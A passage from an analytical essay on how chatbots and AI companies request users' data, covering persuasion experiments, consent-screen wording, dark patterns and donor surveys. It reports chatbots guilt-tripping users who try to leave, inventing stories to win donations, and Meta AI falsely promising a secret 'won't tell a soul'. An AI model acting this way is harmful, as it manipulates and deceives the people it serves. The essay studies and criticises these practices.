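Still, if the two groups were otherwise alike, 76 per cent of the people who talked with the reciprocal version would have refused the form, but only 7 per cent disclosed nothing to the chatbot. So at least nine in ten of those who would have refused the form must have told the chatbot something.

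One likely reason is that users could refuse the form with a single click, while chatbot users had to avoid one question after another. A company that respects a user's refusal on a consent screen should therefore also stop its chatbot from asking for the same information later.

### Chatbots that collect for charity

Charity experiments come closer to prosocial framing, because the chatbot asks people to help someone else. In 2019 Wang and colleagues, who wanted to build chatbots that could persuade people to donate, published PersuasionForGood, a collection of conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to do so. According to *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026), the strategies that researchers have labelled in these conversations include making a small request first and arousing emotions such as empathy or guilt. Wang and colleagues found that a strategy's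 effect could depend on the personality of the person being persuaded.

In some of these experiments, even recent ones, a person plays the chatbot. In *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024), a researcher in another room typed the chatbot's lines from a script, using either emotional or logical appeals to help homeless animals. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), language models wrote appeals that raised slightly more money than those written by people competing for a $10 prize. But the potential donors had at most ten cents to give, and they read a message instead of talking with a chatbot.

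Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, recruited 360 people in Britain and the European Union who had given to charity before. Each had a live three-minute conversation with a chatbot that asked for donations to an invented wildlife charity. The eight chatbot personalities covered every combination of three traits: optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give.

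Donations didn't differ significantly among the eight personalities. The pessimistic chatbots as a group raised slightly more than the optimistic ones, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance, and attitude accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in donations. The researchers had predicted that the optimistic chatbots would raise more.

The pessimistic chatbots had clearer effects on how people felt. Participants trusted them slightly less, thought them less competent and felt worse after talking with them. In general, people gave about €0.97 more for each extra point of trust they had in a chatbot. If pessimism does raise donations, it must do so despite lowering trust.

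Genç and colleagues suggest that pessimistic language puts people in a bad mood, which makes them more likely to comply. But in their data, people who felt better after the conversation gave more, which is a reason to doubt this explanation. A bleak account may instead have made the animals' need seem more urgent. The difference in donations was also so small and uncertain that the pessimistic language may have had no effect on them.

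The study gives limited evidence about moral appeals because every chatbot asked for money, so no group showed what people would have given without an appeal, and because nobody had to give up their own money. The null result for authority is also weak. When the researchers asked other people to identify each chatbot's traits, only 59 per cent correctly said whether it was authoritative or submissive.

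The researchers also instructed the chatbots to invent realistic data and stories that suited their personality. This was harmless with an invented charity and a virtual €10, but a company could give the same instruction to a chatbot that asks for health data. The chatbot would then tell users about patients who don't exist, possibly a different one for each user.

### Appeals when the user says goodbye

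Companion apps already make emotional appeals, though usually to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 1,200 farewell messages to chatbots on six apps, 200 on each, and examined the replies. On five of the apps, an average of 37 per cent of replies used at least one manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. The rate ranged from 14 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. (The figure in the paper's abstract is 43 per cent, which doesn't match these results.) The sixth, Flourish, designed to support wellbeing, used none.

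The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each participant talked with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received one of six replies. They could then leave or continue for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average time the user stayed | Average number of further messages |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A needy plea not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
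| A complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did. The needy reply ("I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!") is the closest to a guilt appeal. It more than doubled the time people stayed, but had the smallest effect of the five.

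The researchers asked participants how they had felt when they read the reply, then tested which feelings accounted for the extra messages. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the effect of every tactic, because people stayed to argue or complain. Guilt and enjoyment did not explain any of the extra messages.

Guilt appeals may still work when a chatbot asks for data. This experiment measured continued use, not contributions, and the needy reply appealed to the supposed feelings of a chatbot that people had used for 15 minutes. An appeal on behalf of sick children would give them a better reason to feel guilty, and De Freitas and colleagues note that guilt usually depends on an established relationship. Continued use can still lead to contributions, because an app that trains on its users' chats gets more data from every extra message.

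Many people stayed partly out of politeness. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people sent at least one more message. Users replied politely in 43 per cent of them and repeated that they wanted to go in 75 per cent. Some promised to come back later. People who find it hard to end a conversation with a chatbot may also find it hard to refuse when it asks for their data.

In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of these farewell exchanges and imagined using the app. The needy plea and the grabbed arm made them much more likely to say they would stop using it. The hint had no such effect, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The hint, which had kept people longest, would therefore have done the company little harm. As with Zhan and colleagues' reciprocal chatbots, users' complaints would be a poor way to detect the tactic.

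### Noticing a tactic and resisting it

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 people about 11 manipulative tactics that chatbots use. For each tactic, participants compared a manipulative and a neutral answer to the same question, then said whether either seemed manipulative or deceptive. Two tactics involved personal information. In one, the chatbot asked an intimate question without prompting, and in the other, it drew conclusions about the user from earlier remarks.

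Participants were good at spotting tactics that broke an obvious rule. Thirty-one of the 34 noticed when a chatbot promoted particular products, but only 17 noticed excessive flattery. Many saw flattery as ordinary politeness. Others paid attention only to whether the chatbot had answered the question, or assumed that it knew better than they did.

The paper gives two conflicting figures for how often participants recognised the tactic: 83 per cent of cases, and about 7.5 of the 11 on average, which is 68 per cent. The higher figure may include people who recognised a tactic only after the interviewer had explained it. Recognition would probably be lower in everyday use, where nobody shows users a neutral answer for comparison or asks whether they feel manipulated. The participants were also all between 18 and 29.

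People who recognised a tactic didn't always object to it. They preferred the manipulative answer in 57 of the 310 cases that the researchers counted as recognised. One participant thought an unexpected personal question would be fun if they were chatting for entertainment. The same participant said the chatbot's question crossed a line and made them uncomfortable, but didn't call it manipulative. Shi and colleagues' interviews suggest that a chatbot's request for data could trouble people who wouldn't describe or report it as manipulation.

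Warnings might help people who fail to notice manipulation. For *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built a cartoon dog that sits beside a chat and barks when a separate AI model detects a manipulative message. They asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that sent ten manipulative messages. For example, it warmly praised one hotel even though a nearby alternative was cheaper and had better reviews.

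People who received no warnings followed 72 per cent of the manipulative suggestions, compared with 54 per cent when the dog barked and showed a message that people could dismiss. Half of the people without warnings chose the worse hotel, compared with 13 per cent of those who saw them. Making people write a reply before they could continue didn't help more than the dismissible message, and may have helped less. Explaining the tactics beforehand produced a smaller drop that could have been due to chance. With only 30 people in each group, the study was too small to rank these methods reliably.

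Participants could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80 per cent never flagged a manipulative one, and flagging was no more common among people who saw the successful warnings. Those people may have become more cautious without being able to say why.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues didn't test requests for data, and a warning about such requests would be harder to design. People lose nothing by rejecting an overpriced hotel, but if they reject an honest request, they may withhold data that would have helped others. A warning that appeared whenever a chatbot mentioned patients or children would discourage fair appeals as well as unfair ones. A company or regulator would need to test a warning's effect on both before using it.

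### The missing experiment

The closest study is *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026). Participants talked with a working chatbot about Swiss ballot initiatives, then decided whether to donate their conversations. The researchers varied how transparent the request was and how much control donors had, but not whether the request appealed to the good of others. They measured only willingness to donate, and neither stored nor trained on the conversations of people who agreed.

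In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), a bot also made a request of this kind outside the laboratory, inviting Reddit users to talk about how they behaved on the site. The message said that the sender was a bot designed by researchers and that anyone who replied would be joining a study, and it linked to an explanation of what data the researchers would collect. A chatbot can evidently ask for a contribution and give the main facts in a few sentences. But the researchers changed both the invitation and other parts of the procedure between two rounds of the study, so comparing the rounds can't isolate the effect of the wording.

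To fill the gap, researchers could work with a free health chatbot whose operator really does plan to publish a model trained on users' conversations. An appeal to community would then be true, and nobody would need to deceive participants about the purpose. After getting an answer to a question of their own, users would receive a request to share that conversation. The researchers would randomly assign them to one of four groups:

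- a neutral request on a consent screen
- the same request on a consent screen, with an appeal to help people like them
- the neutral request, made by the chatbot in the conversation
- the request with the appeal, made by the chatbot in the conversation

Every version would give the same facts about who reads the conversations and how long the operator keeps them. Let *s*₀ and *s*₁ be the shares of people who agree on the screen without and with the appeal, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ the corresponding shares when the chatbot asks. The appeal raises agreement by *s*₁ − *s*₀ on the screen and by *c*₁ − *c*₀ in conversation. What the chatbot adds to the force of the appeal is

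*D* = (*c*₁ − *c*₀) − (*s*₁ − *s*₀).

This separates two effects that are easy to confuse. If people find it harder to say no to a chatbot, *c*₀ and *c*₁ will both be high, but *D* may be zero. If a moral appeal is more persuasive when it comes from something that has just helped them, *D* will be positive.

If about a quarter of people agree, the trial would need roughly 2,400 people in each group, or nearly 10,000 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a *D* of five percentage points. Zhan and colleagues had about 125 people for each of their four strategies. Testing appeals to duty and science as well would take another four groups. A university would find this expensive, but a company with millions of users could do it easily.

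Agreement alone wouldn't show whether the appeal was fair, so this trial would also need the comprehension questions, the later chance to withdraw and the opt-out setting suggested earlier. The researchers should also ask people who refused how the request made them feel, and check whether they stopped using the chatbot.

In the four main groups, the chatbot should use fixed wording so that the comparison is fair. A fifth group could receive appeals that the model composes itself, as it might in a real product. The researchers would need to read these appeals, because models don't always follow instructions. In the AI Watchdog study, human coders checked 51 messages that were supposed to be manipulative, and each coder found manipulation in only 45. In this experiment, coders would look for invented patients, exaggerated benefits and omitted facts.

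The result would affect how to supervise such requests. If *D* were close to zero, an ethics committee could learn most of what it needed by testing the appeal on a consent screen. If *D* were large, an appeal that was acceptable on a screen could be too forceful in a conversation, so the committee would have to test it in both.

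## What AI assistants and apps say when they ask

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all tell users that training on users' data will improve the assistant, and all but xAI mention a benefit to other people. Most of the wording below comes from company pages that were online in the second half of 2026. Meta's announcement dates from April 2025 and xAI's consumer guide from May 2025, so their wording may have changed since.

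### "For everyone"

OpenAI's setting for training on ChatGPT conversations is called "Improve the model for everyone", which appeals to community. MSPoweruser, in *OpenAI reveals that data from free and Plus users is used*, called this a "very clever name" to hide the setting under. On the page that explains the setting, OpenAI puts the user's own benefit first, saying that training makes its models "better at solving your specific problems" and also improves their general capabilities and safety. One version of this explanation begins "When you allow your content to be used", while the March 2026 version has "When you share your content with us". Both wordings imply that the user has taken some action, which isn't true of a user who has never opened the settings.

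Claude's equivalent setting is called "Help Improve our AI models", according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* Anthropic goes further in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, telling users that it uses their data "solely to make Claude better for everyone". In context, this rules out selling the data or building profiles of people. Taken literally, it is too strong, since a better Claude also earns Anthropic more money.

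Google makes no appeal in its main Gemini setting, "Keep activity", which controls both whether it saves users' chats and whether it trains on them. It does make one in a second setting, which lets it use their audio, videos and shared screens to improve its services "for everyone". That setting is off by default, so Google has to give users a reason to turn it on. The main setting was on by default for adults when Google described it in March 2025, so Google didn't need to persuade them. The name "Keep activity" may even tell people less than the name of OpenAI's setting does, because it sounds as if it only affects chat history.

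Meta and Microsoft make more specific claims. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced training on adults' public posts in the EU and on people's chats with Meta AI. Meta promised this would "better support millions of people and businesses in Europe" by teaching its models about their cultures, languages and history. An appeal to community is strongest when a company asks a group whose data it lacks, and this one comes close to that. Outsiders could also test part of the promise, for example by comparing how well Meta's models handle Finnish before and after the training.

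Microsoft's help page for Copilot uses the vaguer phrase "a better experience for you and others", but *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* explains that conversations with consumers make the training data more diverse and that the models can learn colloquial phrases and local references from them. Microsoft believes this will lead to "more inclusive, relevant products". It adds in the same passage that its models can learn from its advertising segments what consumers find interesting and compelling. Slang from groups that the models understand poorly could well make Copilot more inclusive, but it is hard to see how the advertising data would.

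xAI (2025) describes its mission as advancing "our collective understanding of the universe", so it has the most obvious opening for an appeal to science. It doesn't use it when it explains training on chats with its assistant, Grok. There it promises "more accurate, relevant, and engaging responses", along with better capabilities and safety. None of the phrases quoted here tells users that they ought to help, either. Nearly all of them appeal to community, and most don't say how large the benefit is or how anyone would know.

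OpenAI makes a different kind of request to businesses that build on its models. It doesn't train on their data by default, so it has to ask. It tells them that they currently face limits in adapting the models to their needs, and that sharing feedback or test data is "one way to contribute to this improvement". Unlike consumers, who contribute data by default, businesses contribute none if they ignore the request.

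| Company | Words used | Stated beneficiaries | Default | How to refuse | Retention | Feedback used after refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Improve the model for everyone" | The user and everyone else | On | A switch in settings; chat history stays | Saved chats stay until the user deletes them; temporary chats for up to 30 days | Yes, with the entire conversation |
| Anthropic | "Help Improve our AI models" | "All users" | On in the 2025 pop-up; new users choose at signup | A switch in settings | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off | Yes, with the entire conversation |
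| Google | "Keep activity"; "for everyone" when asking for audio | Users, the public and Google | On for adults (2025); audio off | A switch, but some features stop working | 18 months unless changed; 72 hours with the setting off; up to three years for chats that people have reviewed | Yes, with the last 24 hours of chats |
| Meta (2025) | "Better support millions of people and businesses in Europe" | Europeans | On | An objection form for people in the EU | Unclear | Unclear |
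| Microsoft (Copilot app before August 2026) | "A better experience for you and others" | The user and others | On | Separate switches for text and voice | 18 months | Not addressed |
| xAI (2025) | "Improve the model" | People who use Grok | Not stated | A switch in settings, though not for all signed-out users | As long as the user keeps the chats; usually up to 30 days after deletion | Yes |

### What a refusal costs and covers

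Users can change a switch in a settings menu in seconds once they find it, so the companies differ less in how hard it is to refuse than in what happens afterwards. ChatGPT users who turn off training keep their saved chats and can use the product as before. But OpenAI has a separate control for coding environments in Codex, its programming tool. And OpenAI may train on what people type in sessions under its Trusted Access programs, which support sensitive work such as cybersecurity, even if they have turned training off, to strengthen its safeguards against misuse.

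Users who refuse training lose more at Google, because the "Keep activity" setting also controls other features. Turning it off disconnects Gemini from apps such as Google Workspace and stops users from assigning it tasks that need a remote browser. A person who wants the assistant to read their email must therefore let Google train on their chats, so Google can get that agreement without a moral appeal. Some of these features might not work without saved data, which would explain why Google needs to save the chats, but not why it couldn't offer separate settings for saving and training, as OpenAI does. Google also tells users that no Gemini setting stops it from turning their chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

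Microsoft lets Copilot users refuse to let their data be used for training and still keep personalisation, but the refusal doesn't cover "other general product or system improvements" or advertising. These terms apply to the older Copilot app, and the new version released on 18 August 2026 has its own privacy articles. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that in September Microsoft also replaced specific opt-out language in its privacy statement with broader controls over personalisation. The new wording doesn't by itself show that Microsoft withdrew the choice, but users who relied on the old description would have to check the statement again.

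Meta's users have to do the most work to object. In 2025 the company sent people in the EU notices explaining how the training would improve "the overall user experience", with a link to an objection form. According to BGR, Meta said it had made this form "easy to find, read, and use". Comparitech's August 2026 guide to reaching and completing the form has 13 steps. Users have to explain their objection and, in some countries, verify their email address. The link in the 2025 notice was presumably quicker, but it only helped people who acted on the notice.

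In 2024, the social network X introduced a setting for Grok with a promise to the individual user: "To continuously improve your experience". iDrop News' *X (Twitter) Training Grok AI on Tweets Without User Opt-In* complained that X had turned it on for everyone without telling them. Users who untick the box today stop X and xAI from using their personal data to create or fine-tune models. But Grok-powered features can still learn from what those users do on the site, according to Redact, which sells a tool for deleting online data.

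### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Anthropic's 2025 request is the best-documented case, because the company published its reasons and others kept records of the terms and the screen users saw. According to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), Anthropic had previously trained on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly turned training on. On 28 August it announced that users of its Free, Pro and Max plans would have to decide whether to allow training on new chats and coding sessions, and on old ones that they resumed. Anthropic uses the entire conversation, so a user who allowed training and added one line to a chat from the previous year presumably made all of it available.

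The deadline was originally 28 September, but Anthropic later moved it to 8 October, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. The company said that keeping consenting users' data for five years instead of 30 days would support model development and safety improvements.

Anthropic put safety first among its reasons for users to participate. It told them, "By participating, you'll help us improve model safety", and explained that its systems would detect harmful content more accurately and flag fewer harmless conversations. It gave scams and abuse as examples of harmful use. It then promised better coding, analysis and reasoning, "ultimately leading to better models for all users". It also said it would filter or obscure sensitive data and would not sell users' data to third parties.

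Existing users saw the request in a pop-up. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* describes a large black "Accept" button, a faint "Not now", and a small toggle for training that Anthropic had turned on by default. The toggle came with the words "You can help improve Claude". The Accept button also covered the new terms, so users willing to accept the terms but not the training had to notice the toggle, switch it off and then click Accept.

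The Decoder objected to the positive framing of the toggle, but it mostly criticised the size of the button, the preset toggle and the difficulty of finding out how to change the setting later. It argued that European law doesn't recognise consent given through a preselected box. Wheeler was also concerned about the default, which brought Anthropic into line with other large AI providers.

If Anthropic had kept "You can help improve Claude" but set the toggle to off, the sentence would have had to persuade people to switch it on, and anyone who clicked Accept without reading would have shared nothing. If it had left the toggle on but replaced the sentence with "Train on my chats and keep them for five years", careful readers would have been better informed, but people who clicked Accept without looking would still have agreed. The default decided the outcome for those people. The wording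 could only affect people who noticed the toggle, perhaps by making some of them feel mean about switching it off.

The number of people in each group is unknown. A screenshot shows what users could see but not what they noticed, and finding that out would require comparing agreement rates under different versions of the pop-up. A screenshot also doesn't show why the company chose the design, which matters for deciding what to call it. A critic can apply the OECD's definition of a dark pattern by looking at the design and its likely effect. But for Noggle or for Susser and colleagues, whether the pop-up was manipulative depends on what its designers believed and wanted, and only evidence from inside Anthropic could settle that.

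Anthropic's other pages suggest that its safety reason is weaker than it sounds. According to *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic may use conversations that its systems flag for safety review to train its safety models, whether or not the user has allowed training. The company therefore already had many of the chats that would best teach a filter to recognise abuse. A user who agreed would mainly add conversations that its systems had not flagged. These could still help, since a filter also has to learn what harmless conversations look like, and some abuse goes undetected. The reason is therefore probably true, but refusing would not deprive Anthropic of evidence about scammers. OpenAI and xAI also mention safety as a reason for training on users' chats, but explain less about how the chats would help.

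Reports disagree about what happened to people who did nothing. The Decoder wrote that anyone who didn't opt out by the deadline would be allowing training. Anthropic said that people who hadn't chosen by then would have to choose to keep using Claude. Anthropic's help pages describe the arrangement as training "if you choose to allow us". ConductAtlas' *Model Training Opt-Out Exception* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's consumer terms, which allow training "unless you opt out". Both descriptions have some basis, because users did not agree by ignoring the pop-up but could agree by accepting the new terms without touching the toggle.

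By the same standard, several competitors did worse. Claude's users at least saw a screen that mentioned training, and had almost six weeks to decide. The Decoder notes that OpenAI had quietly trained by default from the start, so a person can use ChatGPT for years without seeing a request. X opted its users in without notice. Anthropic probably drew more criticism because it changed its practice publicly, which gave journalists a visible change to report.

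### A thumbs-down after opting out

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all reserve the right to train on feedback from people who have opted out of training. If one of them clicks thumbs-down to report a wrong answer, they may therefore hand over a conversation they wanted to keep out of training.

The companies collect different amounts of data with feedback. Google takes a day's chats and material from connected apps, whereas Anthropic takes only the rated conversation and leaves out raw content from connected services unless the user has copied it into the chat. Anthropic also removes the user's identity from the feedback and doesn't combine it with their other conversations. However, it keeps the rated conversation for up to five years, about 60 times as long as the usual 30 days for a user who has refused training. xAI says it may use the feedback for training but doesn't say how much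 of the conversation it collects with it.

A developer can't learn much from a thumbs-down without seeing the answer the user rated. Google adds that people must review feedback to deal with the problems it raises, sometimes because the law requires it. These reasons justify reading the exchange, but they don't obviously justify training on it or keeping it for years when the user has refused both for everything else.

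ConductAtlas rates Anthropic's exceptions for feedback and flagged chats as "high severity" and warns that they could affect a significant portion of a user's conversations. They don't affect someone who never rates an answer and whose chats are never flagged. The most exposed users are those who often rate answers, and they may do so because they want to help. xAI tells users that they can "help improve Grok by rating its responses". A small appeal like this attached to a rating button can undo a refusal that the user made in the settings, unless the company explains the consequence next to the button.

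### Thirty-seven dark patterns

The broadest survey of manipulative chatbot design comes from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, started from existing research instead of from chatbots. They collected dark patterns that other researchers had described on websites, in games and in other technologies, drawing on hundreds of taxonomies, and kept those that could apply to chatbots. They then worked out how each pattern might appear in a conversation, looked for examples in current products, and sorted the resulting 37 patterns into five groups. Nine patterns concern data:

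- Default Sharing: the company stores everything a user types unless the user prevents it.
- Disguised Data Collection: the company says it needs data to improve its services, but also uses the data to build profiles.
- Privacy Zuckering: the chatbot draws out more information than the user meant to give.
- Just Between You and Us: the chatbot implies that a conversation is private when people at the company can read it.
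- Personal Information Public: the company exposes private data to others without clear consent, for example by making a chat public when the user only meant to send it to a friend.
- Coercion: the user must give data to get or keep access to something.
- Safety Blackmail: the chatbot asks for extra information when the user is worried or in a hurry.
- Address Book Leeching: the company collects the user's contacts without meaningful consent.
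- Difficult to Delete: the company makes it hard to remove an account or its data.

A tenth, Bad Defaults, belongs to the group on misleading information and includes training on users' chats unless they opt out.

Joshi and colleagues say that default sharing is often tied to a promise of "improving services". Their examples of what lies behind such promises range from seemingly innocuous to "deeply coercive". They object that users can't know which data an improvement requires, and so can't tell an honest request from a pretext. They also say that Meta AI doesn't let users opt out of having their chats used for training. This seems to conflict with the objection form Meta offers in Europe. Meta's own summary mentions objecting only to the use of "public data", although Comparitech's guide advises people to include chatbot interactions in their objection.

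No pattern in the full list, including its appendix, explicitly covers appeals to duty, community or science. The closest is Agents Playing on Emotions, which the researchers pair with confirmshaming and define as using shame or guilt to influence decisions. Their example is a chatbot that implies neglect when a user tries to leave. An untrue promise to help other patients would have to count as Disguised Data Collection, and a true but exaggerated one might fit under Selective Framing, their name for presenting information one-sidedly. The list may lack a closer match because it draws on research about shops, games and social networks, which may seldom have appealed to the common good.

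Some of the examples also show how much the labels depend on context. To illustrate Privacy Zuckering, Joshi and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Claude about furniture, and both asked for the dimensions of the room. A human decorator would do the same, and the researchers accept that such questions can be helpful. For Safety Blackmail, they asked ChatGPT how to make sense of lab results. It offered to interpret the user's report, but advised leaving out names and ID numbers. The exchange would look the same whether this was a well-timed attempt to get medical data or just the next useful step. For Coercion, they cite a researcher who lost two years of work after turning off ChatGPT's data consent option. OpenAI now states that turning off training doesn't delete any chats, so either the product has changed or the researcher turned off a different setting.

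The examples show what chatbots can do but don't measure how often they do it. Joshi and colleagues make this point, noting that a chatbot may answer the same message differently next time. They also include patterns they had not seen in any chatbot, such as making users pay to keep a chatbot's memories of them. Luria nonetheless called dark patterns "common" across the major chatbots in an interview for 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*. That may be right, but it would take a sample of ordinary conversations to show it.

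### Counting tracking prompts

The tracking alert on iPhones is a related kind of request, and Apple's guidelines tell developers not to use its text to push people to agree. *ATTention Please! An Investigation of the App Tracking Transparency Permission*, by Mohamed, Arunasalam and colleagues, identifies four ways of breaking those guidelines: misleading users, offering an incentive to allow tracking, using confusing terms, and leaving out the purpose. The researchers trained software to recognise these in the alerts of 4,000 apps and found such violations in 59 per cent of the alerts.

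They also asked 114 people what they thought the alerts meant. Some alerts led people to believe that allowing tracking would guarantee better features, or that refusing would protect all their sensitive data. A chatbot user could easily make similar mistakes, thinking that sharing chats will improve the answers they get, or that turning off training keeps people at the company from reading their conversations.

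These misunderstandings are compatible with DeGiulio and colleagues' finding that framing didn't significantly change how many people agreed. An alert can mislead people without changing many decisions if most people decide from habit or a general dislike of tracking. An audit can therefore show that a text is misleading, but not that it got the company more data.

Auditing the wording of AI consent screens in the same way would be fairly easy, since there are far fewer assistants than iPhone apps. Setting a standard would be harder. Mohamed and colleagues used Apple's rules to determine what counted as a violation, but there is no equivalent list for phrases such as "for everyone".

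### Requests in the middle of a conversation

Consent screens are easier to audit than conversations because their wording is fixed. Joshi and colleagues report a striking example of a request for personal information from a conversation with Meta AI. When they told it that they wanted to share a secret, it replied "spill the tea, I'm all ears" and assured them that the secret was safe. When they asked it to promise, it answered "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul."

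Meta's own account contradicts this. Meta told users in *Privacy Matters* (2023) that it uses both people and software to review interactions with its AI, partly to improve the models. The chatbot's promise was therefore false in the same way as the promises of confidentiality that Zhan and colleagues had their reciprocal chatbots make. Perhaps nobody at Meta wanted the chatbot to say it. A language model trained on human conversation could produce "won't tell a soul" because people usually answer that way. But the reply misleads the user whatever its cause, and Meta is the one that can test for and prevent such replies.

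Some apps revive the older tactic of confirmshaming by offering prewritten answers inside the conversation. 404 Media reported that a companion app called Cute AI begs users not to go and offers two replies, "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". The app is asking for the user's time, but the same buttons would work just as well under a request for a photo or a voice recording.

Research interviews are a more open way to ask, because people who accept an invitation know that the interviewer is there to collect answers, which a person chatting about furniture may not. In July 2026 Anthropic added to its privacy policy a description of the data it collects from people who take part in its studies, surveys or interviews. An open invitation removes one kind of deception, but later questions can still be unfair. If an AI system conducts the interview, it can respond to a hesitant answer with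 a sympathetic follow-up question, and people who agreed to discuss their work may end up talking about their marriage. The invitation would have to state which subjects the interview will cover, who will read the transcript and whether the company will train on it, and the interviewer would have to accept "I'd rather not say" the first time.

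## Surveys of why people contribute and what they expect

A company that labels a switch "Improve the model for everyone" is counting on users to care about other people and to know what improving a model involves. Surveys provide some evidence on both points, though most surveys of motives are about medical research, not chatbots.

### Duty, purpose and self-interest

Skatova and Goulding asked 1,300 people whether they would donate the shopping records from their supermarket loyalty cards to health research. They recruited through British university mailing lists, so 69 per cent of the sample were students. About 54 per cent said they were likely to donate and 31 per cent said they weren't.

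Participants then rated 30 statements about reasons for donating, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers kept 18 of these, which formed three scales, and tested how well each scale predicted willingness to donate, controlling for age, gender, general altruism and scores on the other two scales. The last column gives the change in willingness, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the scale score.

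| Scale | Example of a reason | Average score | Link with willingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social duty (5 statements) | A duty to give back to the community | 2.99 | +0.68 |
| Purpose (7 statements) | Deciding on the basis of how the data will be used | 4.00 | +0.05 |
| Self-interest (6 statements) | Wanting praise and a good reputation | 2.09 | −0.13 |

Duty was by far the strongest predictor of willingness to donate, and Hartl and Schnurr's UK sample later showed a similar pattern. The average participant was neutral about duty, but those who felt it were much more willing to donate. Purpose predicted little, probably because nearly everyone wanted to know what the data was for, which is a reason to tell them.

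The figure for duty is probably too high because some statements on that scale nearly restate the question. One such statement is that, on receiving a request, "I would automatically offer my data".

The negative figure for self-interest is also easy to misread. The self-interest scale covers guilt, praise and self-image, but not money. The figure also compares people whose sense of duty was equally strong. People who scored high on self-interest tended to score high on duty too, so overall they may have been no less willing than anyone else.

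### Why people join a biobank, and what might make them leave

Lifelines is a biobank with about 167,000 participants in the north of the Netherlands. *Demographic and prosocial intrapersonal characteristics of biobank participants and refusers* (Broekstra, Aris-Meijer and colleagues, 2020) compared 2,615 Lifelines participants with 404 people who said they didn't want to join this kind of research.

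Participants were more likely than non-participants to give blood (12 per cent against 5) and to have registered as organ donors (56 per cent against 37), and they gave to charity more often. After the researchers accounted for other differences, blood and organ donation still predicted who had joined, but charitable giving and a standard measure of concern for others did not. The strongest predictor was how much people valued health and health care.

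Broekstra and colleagues nevertheless advise recruiters to emphasise the prosocial benefits of taking part. Their comparison only weakly supports this advice. The participants had joined five to twelve years earlier, and taking part may itself have made them care more about health. Even if they already cared more before joining, a message about medical progress may do little to persuade refusers, who care less about health. It would take an experiment to find out, and the German test of such an appeal on social media users found no significant effect on donations.

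The advice is at least honest for a biobank that does supply medical researchers. Broekstra and colleagues also recommend caution about working with companies, and suggest that trusted hospital researchers could control access to the data. This second recommendation is better because it gives people a better reason to agree by changing what happens to the data, not just what they notice.

*Motives for withdrawal of participation in biobanking* (Broekstra, Aris-Meijer and colleagues, 2021) reports how the same 2,615 participants rated their reasons for joining. Helping future generations averaged 4.2 out of 5, and contributing to health care and to science averaged 4.1 each. Seeing participation as a moral duty averaged only 3.2, below learning about oneself (3.9). Duty also got a middling average in Skatova and Goulding's results. A recruiter who tells people that they ought to take part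 is giving a reason that many existing participants don't strongly share, even though they want the research to help others.

The participants also rated what might make them leave. The strongest reasons were Lifelines becoming a for-profit organisation (4.0) and Lifelines starting to collaborate actively with companies (3.9). A bad experience during a visit scored 3.6. Nobody in the sample had left, so these answers are predictions. The commercial reasons mattered slightly more to people who had joined to benefit society and slightly less to people who had joined for their own benefit.

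Distrust of companies doesn't explain who refused. Participants trusted companies less than government bodies to handle data (2.7 against 3.8 in the 2020 paper and 3.1 against 3.6 in the 2021 one), but refusers trusted companies just as little. Refusers trusted commercial researchers slightly more than participants did, perhaps because the survey team recruited them through a commercial panel that paid them to answer questions.

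Poles seemed more interested in what they would get in return. *Genetic tests as the strongest motivator of cooperation between participants and biobanks* (Majchrowska, Pawlikowski and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,100 adults. Some 77 per cent said that genetic tests for disease risk would encourage them to give a sample, and 65 per cent said a small payment would. However, the list of incentives included nothing about helping others, and Skatova and Goulding's final questionnaire included nothing about payment, so each team could find only the motives it had asked about.

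Private status was among the least attractive features of a biobank on the Polish list. But cooperation with drug and biotechnology companies appealed about as much as cooperation with foreign scientific centres, so commercial involvement may not always put people off to the same degree.

Personal benefit may matter for AI products too. Frik, Bernd and colleagues worked with eBay on *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), which examined 32 AI products that ask for feedback. They found that designers commonly neglected what users would get out of giving it.

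### What chatbot users know about training

In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026, 53 per cent didn't know, or weren't sure, that most chatbots train on users' conversations by default, and 58 per cent were uncomfortable with the practice. DuckDuckGo didn't weight the results, and it benefits from them because it advertises its own chat service as private. The share who didn't know could be higher than reported, because people sometimes claim to know a fact when a survey mentions it.

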